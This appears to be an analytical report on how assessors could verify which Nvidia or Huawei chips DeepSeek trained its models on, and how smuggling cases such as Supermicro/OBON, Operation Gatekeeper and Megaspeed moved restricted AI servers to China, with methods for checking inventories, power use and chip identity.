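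The cost figures differ for the same reason. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that running the clusters had cost another $944 million. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million covers only the assumed rent for the chip-hours it declared for the final run, so it could be accurate even if the company owns a billion dollars' worth of servers.

The network paper seems harder to reconcile with the larger figure. In it, DeepSeek writes that its network could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but that it installed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". But that describes a single network, and SemiAnalysis believes the company's chips are in several places.

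The estimate also has weaknesses. H800s and H100s account for only 20,000 of the 50,000 chips. Most of the rest are presumably H20s, but SemiAnalysis describes H20 orders, and chips cannot be used for training until they are delivered. SemiAnalysis refers readers to its own model of the accelerator market for details, so outsiders cannot easily see how it reached the numbers.

The breakdown matters more than the total in an export case. DeepSeek could have bought H800s and H20s lawfully before the United States restricted them, but the controls have covered the H100 since 2022. If DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s in China, someone would have to explain how they got there. However, "access" could also mean DeepSeek rented them abroad.

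### The House committee and Nvidia's records

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) published a report on DeepSeek in April 2025 and summarized its main findings in a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The committee had concluded that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure tied to a Chinese military company, censors its answers, steals intellectual property from American AI firms and runs on advanced Nvidia chips that the United States restricts.

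Only the last finding concerns hardware, and the summary does not establish whether the chips were bought lawfully. The H800 is restricted today, but a company that bought H800s before October 2023 did so lawfully. An assessor would need to know the chip models and the purchase dates.

The letter is mostly about technical support. The committee had obtained documents from Nvidia, and its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that they show Nvidia's staff helping DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800s. He acknowledged that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time and that Nvidia treated it as an ordinary commercial partner. He did not allege that Nvidia had sold DeepSeek chips unlawfully.

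The documents are good evidence that Nvidia and DeepSeek worked together, but not independent evidence of the number of GPU hours DeepSeek declared. Moolenaar quotes an internal Nvidia report according to which V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The same words appear in the abstract of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, and its introduction contains another phrase he quotes from Nvidia's records, "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Someone at Nvidia most likely copied both phrases from the published report. To confirm the hours independently, an assessor would want messages or logs in which Nvidia's engineers described the cluster from their own work on it.

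### Allegations that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips

In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with several thousand Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips first went into data centres in countries that permitted their sale, where companies that develop server equipment inspected them. Smugglers then allegedly dismantled the hardware and shipped it to China. The Information attributed this to unnamed sources and did not identify the countries.

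If the account is correct, the inspectors may have done their job properly, because the chips left only after the visit.

Nvidia replied that smuggling of this kind "seems far-fetched" but that it pursued any tip it received, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*.

The allegation became more credible on February 23, 2026, when a senior Trump administration official repeated part of it. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond, and the Chinese embassy criticised US export controls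 in general terms.

Reuters calls this a confirmation by the US government, but the official was anonymous and named no source. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government had its own evidence or had heard the story from the same people as The Information. Two former White House officials Reuters interviewed spoke as if DeepSeek's use of smuggled chips were an established fact, but they offered no further evidence.

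The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove "technical indicators" of American chips before the release. This makes the allegation harder to test, because an assessor who finds no indicators cannot tell whether DeepSeek removed them or never used the chips.

The timing also leaves some doubt. The official expected the model within as little as a week, but V4 appeared about two months later. DeepSeek could have trained the model further in between, on the same chips or on others.

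As of early December 2026, the claim about Blackwells is still an allegation. Neither Bloomberg's summary of The Information's account nor the official's statement identifies a seller, a shipment or a serial number. Investigators need that kind of detail in a case such as the Singapore server fraud.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's own technical report, describes two models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion.

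The V4 report is detailed about almost everything except the training hardware. It gives the number of layers, the learning rates and the batch sizes, but omits the "Compute Clusters" section and the introductory table of chip-hours that the V3 report included. DeepSeek does not explain the change. It may have wanted to hide Blackwells, to avoid another political argument about its chips, or to avoid advertising its use of American hardware while Beijing was urging companies to buy Chinese chips.

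Without the chip-hours, an assessor can do only the first half of the V3 calculation. For V4-Pro it gives:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about three times the figure for V3 and 3% below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The rule of thumb leaves out attention, which added about 12% in DeepSeek's own count for V3. V4's form of attention needs less compute, so it could add less, but post-training adds further compute. The true total could easily be above the threshold.

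The result also allows a rough test of whether DeepSeek needed Blackwells. The table shows how long different clusters would take to pre-train V4-Pro, assuming every chip ran at 35% of its 16-bit peak, as in the V3 run. The speed of the B200, a Blackwell chip, is calculated from its TPP of 36,000.

| Cluster | Assumed speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | Time to pre-train V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
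| 2,048 H800s | 343 | 160 days |
| 10,000 H800s | 343 | 33 days |
| 3,000 B200s | 779 | 48 days |

Sixteen months passed between the releases of V3 and V4. Even the old cluster could have pre-trained V4-Pro in that time, and V4-Flash would have added only about a quarter to the work. So the size of the model is not evidence that DeepSeek had Blackwells. But DeepSeek also has to run experiments and serve millions of users, so it would still have good reason to want Blackwells.

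The report's wording suggests that DeepSeek did at least some of the training on Nvidia chips. To make training repeatable, DeepSeek changed how the model adds up results in the backward pass, a step needed only in training, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The new version gives each "SM" its own storage for these sums. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for the blocks of processing units in its GPUs. DeepSeek also refers to "our GPU cluster" when it describes post-training. But H800s, H100s and Blackwells all have SMs, so the wording does not show whether DeepSeek could lawfully have bought the chips it used.

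DeepSeek also writes in the report that it tested one technique, which overlaps communication with computation, on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. The speed gains it reports are for inference and for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores. DeepSeek released only the Nvidia version of the code.

### Pre-training, post-training and inference

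News reports often describe a model as "running on" or "trained on" a chip without saying which stage they mean. The stage matters for V4, because different organisations have used different chips at each one.

Inference is the easiest stage to move from one chip to another, since anyone with the weights can run the model. DeepSeek served V3 and its reasoning model R1 on H800s, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper about running the same models on a Huawei system. When V4 came out, LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running language models, supported it from the first day on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, among others. SemiAnalysis notes that Huawei demonstrated V4 on Ascend chips equally early, and that Nvidia's own inference software did not work well with the model. None of this is evidence about training, since V4's quick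 appearance on Blackwells would count no more than its equally quick appearance on Ascend chips.

Post-training needs more computing and more complicated software, but an outside team can also do it. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model had been post-trained on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The announcement called this "full-parameter" post-training, which adjusts all the weights instead of a small added set. According to Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, the news attracted attention because Chinese chips already coped with inference but struggled with training.

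A paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), apparently describes the same project. The team further trained DeepSeek's released V4 weights to solve operations research problems, such as scheduling and transport planning. V4-Pro's average score on four tests rose from 70% to 77%. The team's first attempt, with publicly available software settings, used less than 12% of the chips' peak speed. After many improvements, the team reached 34%, about the same share of the 16-bit peak as DeepSeek's V3 run.

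This is good evidence that Ascend chips can train a model as large as V4 with reasonable efficiency. It does not show which chips DeepSeek used, because the team started from a finished model and the institute's supervised training used only about 10,000 examples. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which would have taken even 1,000 H800s almost eleven months at the speed they reached for V3.

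DeepSeek may have used several kinds of chip. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers, which is inference, and adjusting the model's weights. A developer could generate the answers on Huawei's Ascend chips and do everything else on Nvidia's. If DeepSeek did this for V4, it could be true both that Huawei chips helped to train the model and that DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia hardware.

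### Reports about V5

DeepSeek may use Huawei's chips for the whole of its next model, V5. On November 3, 2026, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing several industry sources, reported that DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the hardware as the Ascend 950, which is newer than the 910C. The reported plan covers pre-training, but DeepSeek had not confirmed it or announced a release date, as Radar Digital's *DeepSeek V5 could be trained with Huawei Ascend 950 in 2027* (2026) notes.

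DeepSeek and Huawei have prepared for closer cooperation. In September, DeepSeek said it had worked with Huawei on a system of 128 Ascend 950s, improving the calculations and the communication between chips, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026). That is far too few chips to pre-train a model like V4 in a reasonable time, but enough to develop the software for a larger cluster.

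According to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), V5 would be the first major DeepSeek model pre-trained on Ascend chips, and the company had used Chinese chips mainly for inference until then. If so, DeepSeek must have pre-trained V4 on other hardware. Given the wording of DeepSeek's own report, that hardware was most likely Nvidia chips, though not necessarily Blackwells.

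If DeepSeek announces that it trained V5 on Ascend chips, an assessor could ask which of the two versions of the 950 it used. Huawei designed the 950DT for training and for generating text, with 144 gigabytes of memory that can move 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR is mainly for reading a user's input before the model answers, and its memory moves only 1.6 terabytes a second. A company that bought mostly 950PRs would probably be planning to serve a model rather than pre-train one. The assessor could separately try to establish the chips' origin by examining them.

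### Clues in code and number formats

DeepSeek publishes its weights and some of its software, so an assessor could look for traces of the training hardware in them. *DeepGEMM*, DeepSeek's library for multiplying matrices, has supported both Hopper and Blackwell chips since July 2025, five months before The Information's report. This is weak evidence of what DeepSeek trained on, because many of the software's users around the world own Blackwells lawfully, and a programmer needs only a few rented chips to write and test such code.

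DeepSeek wrote most of V4's specialised code in TileLang, a programming language that hides many of the differences between chips. Expansión lists versions of TileLang for Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Huawei hardware. The model's design does not tie it to one manufacturer either. AMD has published instructions for pre-training V4-Flash on its MI355X chips, although they use 16-bit arithmetic instead of DeepSeek's lower-precision formats.

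Those formats do not show that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips. V4's expert weights use FP4, a 4-bit format that Blackwell chips can calculate in directly and Hopper chips cannot. But the procedure DeepSeek describes in the V4 report does not require such hardware. DeepSeek introduced FP4 during post-training. The training software rounds each weight to 4 bits and converts it back to 8 bits before the calculation, so that the model learns to tolerate the rounding. The conversion back to 8 bits loses nothing, so DeepSeek could reuse its existing FP8 software without modification. An H800 could do all of this. The Ascend 950 also supports 4-bit arithmetic, so the format would not single out Blackwells even if DeepSeek had calculated in it directly.

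Another clue is that V4 no longer has V3's limit on how many servers a token may reach. DeepSeek had introduced the limit because the links between its servers were slow, and its removal might mean that the company had acquired a cluster with faster links. The V4 report includes a formula with which an assessor can examine this idea. Communication takes no extra time if:

peak computing speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6,144 operations per byte

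A Blackwell rack with 72 chips meets the condition. Each B200 has an 8-bit peak of about 4,500 trillion operations per second, and the chips exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second, so the ratio is about 5,000 operations per byte. For H800s in different servers, which are linked at 50 gigabytes per second, the ratio is almost 40,000.

However, chips never reach their peak speed in practice. At the speed of the V3 run, the ratio for H800s would be about 6,900, not far above the limit. V4 also sends each token to six experts instead of eight, which reduces the traffic, and DeepSeek writes that it redesigned how it divides work among chips. The change fits Blackwells well but would also be possible on the old cluster.

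### Inferring the chip from a model's output

*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's answers can reveal the type of chip that produced them. The method works because computers round their results, and different chips do so at different points in a calculation. Suppose a computer rounds to whole numbers after each addition. Adding 100.4 and 0.4, then 0.5, gives 102, but adding 0.4 and 0.5, then 100.4, gives 101. A language model rounds billions of times per answer, so two types of GPU can give slightly different results for the same input.

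The researchers tried two ways of detecting these differences. In the first, they searched for inputs so close to the boundary between two answers that different chips would give different answers. This worked for models that classify images but not for language models. In the second, they collected the scores that a model assigns to possible answers and trained a simple classifier to recognise each chip from the pattern of bits in those scores. When they could run the same model themselves on every candidate chip, they distinguished between GPUs with 84% to 100% accuracy. With access only through a provider's interface, the results were much weaker, at best about three times as good as guessing. The method also failed to distinguish two GPUs of the same generation, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti. An H800 and an H100 might be equally hard to tell apart.

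For V4, the method's main limitation is that it identifies only the chip a model is running on now. An assessor could use it to test whether DeepSeek's online service runs on Nvidia or Huawei chips. If the assessor ran the downloaded weights instead, the method would identify the assessor's own GPU.

Identifying the training chip is harder. The weights result from a vast number of calculations and also depend on the data, the software and the starting values. The ideal way to isolate the chip's effect would be to train the same model on each type of hardware and compare the results, but nobody can afford to do that at V4's scale. The study described by The Indian Express found signs of Blackwell training in the weights of leading Chinese models. Before relying on it, an assessor would want to know how often its test gives the right answer for models whose training chips are known, and whether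 the patterns come from the chip or from a number format that a developer can imitate on other hardware, as DeepSeek did with FP4.

An assessor could learn much more with DeepSeek's cooperation. The company designed V4's training software to be deterministic, so the same data and starting point should produce exactly the same weights. With the data and two copies of the model saved at different points in the run, an assessor could repeat a short stretch of the training on the chips DeepSeek said it had used and check whether the results matched.

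## Supermicro and OBON: following servers through a resale chain

The officials and news reports that accuse DeepSeek of using smuggled Blackwells have not identified a seller or a shipment. In another case, US prosecutors have described an entire resale chain for servers from California-based Supermicro. A federal court in Manhattan unsealed their indictment on March 19, 2026.

### The alleged route

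According to the US Department of Justice's summary of the indictment, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, two Supermicro managers worked with brokers who had customers in China. The managers told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

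The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Exporting any of these to China required a licence, and prosecutors say neither the defendants nor Supermicro had one.

Supermicro sold the servers to Company-1, so its orders and invoices could be accurate about everything except the end user. An assessor with only these records would have concluded that Company-1 had the chips.

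Prosecutors have not named Company-1. In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, identified it as OBON Corp of Bangkok, a firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Reuters could not reach OBON for comment. The identification rests on anonymous sources, and the indictment does not charge Company-1 or its executives.

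### How much went to China

News reports sometimes confuse the two amounts prosecutors give. In 2024 and 2025, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" of servers went to China, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there. The $510 million covers only servers assembled in the United States, while the $2.5 billion apparently includes some assembled elsewhere.

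For an assessor estimating how many chips this chain brought to China, $510 million is therefore the minimum that prosecutors allege, and $2.5 billion is roughly the maximum. Neither figure comes with a chip count. On the rough assumption that a server with eight H100s cost $300,000, $510 million would buy 1,700 servers with 13,600 chips. For $2.5 billion, Company-1 could have bought about 8,300 servers with 67,000 chips.

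Company-1 accounted for 5% of Supermicro's revenue in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). An assessor might search a supplier's published accounts for large customers, as with SpaceX and Anthropic, but American accounting rules require a company to report separately only on customers that bring in 10% or more of its revenue. Supermicro could therefore have left Company-1 out of its published accounts.

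### The defendants and the state of the case

Prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro and was a board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor and broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

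Supermicro is not a defendant. Prosecutors call it only the "U.S. Manufacturer" and allege that the three men deceived its compliance team. The company confirmed that the case concerned two of its employees and a contractor. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that they had deceived the company too, and its independent directors began an investigation. In August, Supermicro said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

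Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, one more than in the original charges. The extra count is obstruction of justice, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Sun must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask him to, and that the court will sentence him on September 8, 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors say he is in Taiwan.

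Sun's plea is stronger evidence of a conspiracy than the indictment, but it proves nothing against Liaw or Chang, and Liaw can still dispute all of it.

Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia for information about the Supermicro servers and about Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. They regard Nvidia as a witness. Its records could help them, since Nvidia should know which chips it sold to Supermicro.

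### How dummy servers got through the checks

Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious, and as Company-1 bought more, the team put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped control what auditors could see.

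By then the real servers had allegedly left for China, so prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical copies of Supermicro's machines, in places where Company-1 claimed to store its purchases. Prosecutors released photographs of some that stood in a rented warehouse for an audit in August 2025. EconoTimes reports that Supermicro's team recorded 2,107 servers that month. Sun allegedly sent one auditor photos and videos of the dummies while the auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense, according to KEYT, a Californian television station.

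The US Commerce Department then planned its own end-use check, an official visit to confirm that the exported servers were where Company-1 said they were. On December 18, 2025, the day before the visit, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker at the warehouse. They unpacked dummy servers, used a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial number stickers, and put the dummies back into Supermicro's boxes. EconoTimes reports that Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

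Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection. They do not say in their summary whether it succeeded, or whether the officials tried to switch on any of the machines. They also do not describe the August audit in detail. However, the auditors did record a count, and a dummy that did not work could pass as a server only if the auditors relied on labels and appearance.

### Checking more than the label

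A serial number on a sticker doesn't prove that the server is in the building, because anyone who sends the real server to China can keep its label, or print a copy, and put it on an empty case. To find out whether the server is there, an inspector has to run it. Standard software can then read the serial numbers of its Nvidia data centre chips, and the inspector can compare them with Nvidia's sales records and with Supermicro's record of which chips went into which server.

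Testing a whole warehouse would take too long. An eight-chip H100 server needs about ten kilowatts, so an ordinary wall socket will not do, and the inspectors may have to carry the machines one by one to a suitable supply. Fortunately they need to test only a few. If a share *d* of the servers are dummies and an inspector tests *n* chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one dummy is:

1 − (1 − d)^n

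One test is enough to find a dummy when every server is a dummy. If half of the 2,107 servers had been dummies, five tests would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one. If only a tenth had been, about 30 tests would have had a 95% chance.

The calculation fails if the buyer chooses which boxes to open. The inspector must choose them, be present for the test and pay for his own hotel. Photographs from the buyer are not a substitute for attending. The alleged preparations in December 2025 took place the day before the visit, so shorter notice might have left Sun too little time.

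Smugglers can still move the servers after an inspection, as they allegedly did with DeepSeek's Blackwells. Repeated inspections would help, as would chips whose identity and location can be verified remotely.

### Testing whether a buyer has enough electricity

Some US officials think Nvidia should have noticed a problem even without inspecting the servers. They say OBON would have needed about 100 megawatts of data centre capacity for the servers it bought, and did not have it, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a new one of that size would have been news.

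The officials' figure is easy to check with Epoch AI's method for data centres. The table divides $2.5 billion by an assumed price per server to estimate the number of servers. It then multiplies the number of chips in them by the power per chip from SpaceX's figures, and by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment. For the B200, it uses the power of the similar GB200.

| If every server held eight | Assumed price per server | Servers | Chips | IT power |
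|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s or H200s | $300,000 | 8,300 | 67,000 | 99 MW |
| B200s | $500,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 87 MW |

The result is close to 100 megawatts in both cases because the newer chips cost more and use more power. An assessor who knows only the total price can therefore make a fair estimate of how much power a buyer will need.

Nvidia rejects the officials' criticism. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". Nvidia argues that a startup can borrow against its servers, which helps it raise money and obtain data centre space. A young company might therefore order servers before it has space for them.

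This defence is reasonable for a first order but gets weaker as the orders continue, because AI chips lose value quickly and a company that has borrowed to buy them needs to earn money from them. Company-1 began buying in 2024, and in August 2025 its auditors were still counting servers in a warehouse. By then, a seller could ask when the first servers had gone into operation, and visit them.

Supermicro was the seller closest to the buyer, and its staff seem to have asked about data centre capacity. Prosecutors allege that Chang helped to produce false lease agreements suggesting that Company-1 had enough space for the servers. If so, the check failed because it relied on evidence from Company-1. A landlord or an electricity company could have confirmed or denied the leases. Satellite images could also have helped, since the cooling for a single 100-megawatt site is hard to hide, but they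 would have been less useful if Company-1 had claimed to rent rooms in several existing buildings.

If a buyer fails the test, the declared site cannot be running all the declared hardware, and someone has to find the rest. The buyer has not necessarily smuggled anything. The servers may be in storage, or the buyer may plan to resell them lawfully.

Some officials have applied the same reasoning to the whole region. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, told Bloomberg he had never had a straight answer about how so many chips could go to Southeast Asia if they were not serving customers in China. But Chinese companies also rent computing capacity in the region, so a regional surplus could come from either smuggling or rental. If one buyer's sites lack the power to run the servers it bought, however, that suggests machines are missing.

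Since November 2026, the Commerce Department has had more opportunity to ask such questions itself. On November 16, according to EconoTimes, the department announced that exports of advanced chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, except for buyers headquartered in the United States.

### Suppliers and final users in other cases

Bloomberg's sources said some of the servers sold to OBON in the Supermicro case went to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, but Alibaba has not been named in court as a possible final user. Alibaba told Reuters that it has no business ties with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and that it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Neither side has published documents. Prosecutors say the defendants' encrypted messages covered where in China the servers should go, so those messages could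 settle the matter if they become public at a trial.

Investigators have had similar trouble identifying the final users in other smuggling cases.

| Case | How the supplier became known | Final user |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, United States | Supermicro confirmed that the case concerned its staff | Not named by prosecutors; anonymous sources named Alibaba, which denies it |
| Operation Gatekeeper, United States | Investigators used shipping papers and other records, but withheld the names | Not named |
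| Greg Lui, United States | Not named in the announcement | "The Chinese government", with no agency named |
| Server fraud, Singapore | A government minister named Dell and Supermicro | Not named |

**Operation Gatekeeper** is the Texas investigation into chips with a fake company's labels. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Hsu and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and he and his company had received more than $50 million from China. Prosecutors had also charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, by the time they announced the operation that December.

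*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement against Yuan, has the best description of the detective work. In May 2025, agents went to a warehouse in New Jersey and found two men covering Nvidia's labels with stickers for "SANDKYAN", a brand that apparently does not exist. The warehouse held more than $30 million worth of hardware but almost no paperwork. The agents recovered one invoice, for 100 H200s that an American supplier had sold to an Australian company, and it listed Australia as the destination. They also found two bills of lading (a carrier's receipts for goods) among discarded packaging, and these identified the seller as a retailer in Massachusetts.

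The agents then searched the database of US export declarations. They found that a New York shipping company had been declaring "adapter groups" and similar goods bound for a freight facility near Toronto's airport. It had stated that the goods needed no licence and had left their export-control classification blank. The American exporter named on the forms had given a Colorado address, but this was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the exporter. One bill of lading named a Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient.

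For another shipment, an employee of Yuan's company sent the agents photographs, the Nvidia labels he had removed and the bill of lading. The agents followed the pallet to another warehouse, opened all 26 boxes and found 85 A100s labeled as "contactor controllers". Records showed that a company in Singapore had bought the chips from the same Massachusetts retailer.

Fox does not name any of the companies. He calls the Hong Kong logistics company the ultimate customer for some of the chips, but a logistics company is unlikely to train AI models, so the final user is probably further down the chain.

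The complaint also shows why an assessor should compare documents with one another. After BIS detained the New Jersey goods, Yuan's colleagues allegedly discussed several false purchase histories to show the agency. In one draft, they warned that a company in the story was a shell that could not survive close scrutiny, and suggested building it a simple website. Yuan allegedly pointed out that the dates on some of the papers would not fit if the story made his own company the customer, though each document might have looked convincing by itself.

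The alleged smugglers seem to have checked their goods more carefully than Supermicro's auditors did. They believed an undercover agent had stolen the New Jersey shipment and agreed to pay him $1 million for its return. Before paying, they sent six people, who opened every box and compared the contents with an inventory and photographs.

Federal agents arrested **Greg Lui**, the owner of Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, on October 1, 2026. In the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), an FBI official alleges that Lui sold the Chinese government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of American technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, he allegedly sent servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 and used false paperwork about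 their destination and users. This is the only one of the four cases in which an official has named a final customer. But no court has tested the claim yet, and it would not help an assessor find the chips, because a government has many agencies and data centres.

**The Singapore case** began in February 2025, when prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. The transactions were worth about $390 million. K. Shanmugam, then Singapore's law minister, said in March 2025 that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which had sent them on to Malaysia. He said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that the authorities did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. Because the alleged victims are the suppliers, a conviction might not establish who the final user was.

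Prosecutors in Taiwan have given more exact quantities. EconoTimes reports that in August 2026 they charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips had entered China. The defendants come from almost every part of the supply chain and include, according to Focus Taiwan, a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two Supermicro sales managers, the head of a distributor, a project manager at a data centre company and the head of a customs clearance firm. If the charges are true, an assessor who asked several of these companies to confirm one another's records could have received the same false answer from each.

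## Megaspeed: comparing import records with chips counted on site

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under US investigation, has bought more Nvidia chips than any other company in Southeast Asia. It rented many of them to Alibaba, which US rules largely allowed until November 2026. US authorities suspect it also sent some to China. Prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed by late November, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, so there is no indictment describing particular shipments, as there is in the Supermicro case. Reporters have instead compared the number of chips Megaspeed imported with the number Nvidia accounted for, and found a difference of about 50,000.

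### The two counts

Bloomberg counted Megaspeed's imports using customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's investigation. More than half were Blackwell chips.

The other count comes from Nvidia, whose staff visited 12 facilities in three countries, belonging to eight data centre companies. Nvidia sent the resulting inventories to BIS and told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be. But Bloomberg's report in Hindustan Times, *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, found that the figure Nvidia had given the US government for its sales to Megaspeed through other companies was 50,000 chips too low. If Bloomberg measured that gap against its full import count,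 Nvidia's figure was about 86,000 chips.

An inspector who checks a building against a list of chips learns only whether those chips are there. Nvidia could therefore have found every chip on its list while more than a third of Megaspeed's imports were elsewhere.

Nvidia's list may have been short simply because its own invoices may not name the final buyer. The company sells most of its data centre GPUs through distributors and server makers, as Tom's Hardware explains. US investigators seem to have expected this, because in May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of "direct or indirect sales" to Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. For a complete list, Nvidia would have needed each server maker's record of which chips went into Megaspeed's machines.

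When Bloomberg asked about the gap, Nvidia replied in December 2025 that it had checked additional Megaspeed warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It would not say how many chips it had found.

The count of 86,000 is also uncertain. Two of the eight data centre companies that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's hardware. They may not know who owns the servers in a hall they rent to someone else, but a lease or a visitor log would settle that quickly.

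### Possible reasons for the gap

| Explanation | Lawful? | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips were in warehouses | Yes | Serial numbers read from running servers, storage bills |
| The chips arrived after the inspection | Yes | Dates of each visit and each delivery |
| The import count includes some chips twice or uses the wrong unit | Yes | Packing lists, export entries, repeated serial numbers |
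| Megaspeed resold the chips in the region | Depends on the buyer and the date | Invoices, the buyer's own inventory |
| Someone declared other goods as Nvidia servers | No, if deliberate | Weights, prices, the seller's invoice |
| Someone sent the chips to China | No, without a licence | Carriers' records, serial numbers found in China |

Several of these could be true at once, and the published figures allow rough tests of some of them.

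Timing could explain about a third of the gap. In November 2025 Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s worth $787 million, according to the same Bloomberg report. If all of these arrived after Nvidia had finished counting, about 32,500 chips would still be missing.

Units are a common source of error in customs data, because an importer may declare chips, circuit boards, servers or whole racks. As with the GB200s at Colossus 2, the customs figure could count single GPUs or two-GPU modules, but the price suggests single GPUs. The November imports cost about $44,900 each, so a rack of 72 would cost $3.2 million. That is close to the price of about $3.45 million per Blackwell system in Megaspeed's internal papers, which Reuters reviewed. If the figure counted modules, a rack would have cost only $1.6 million. However, 17,544 chips would fill 243 racks with 48 left over, so either some parts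 travelled separately or the records are incomplete.

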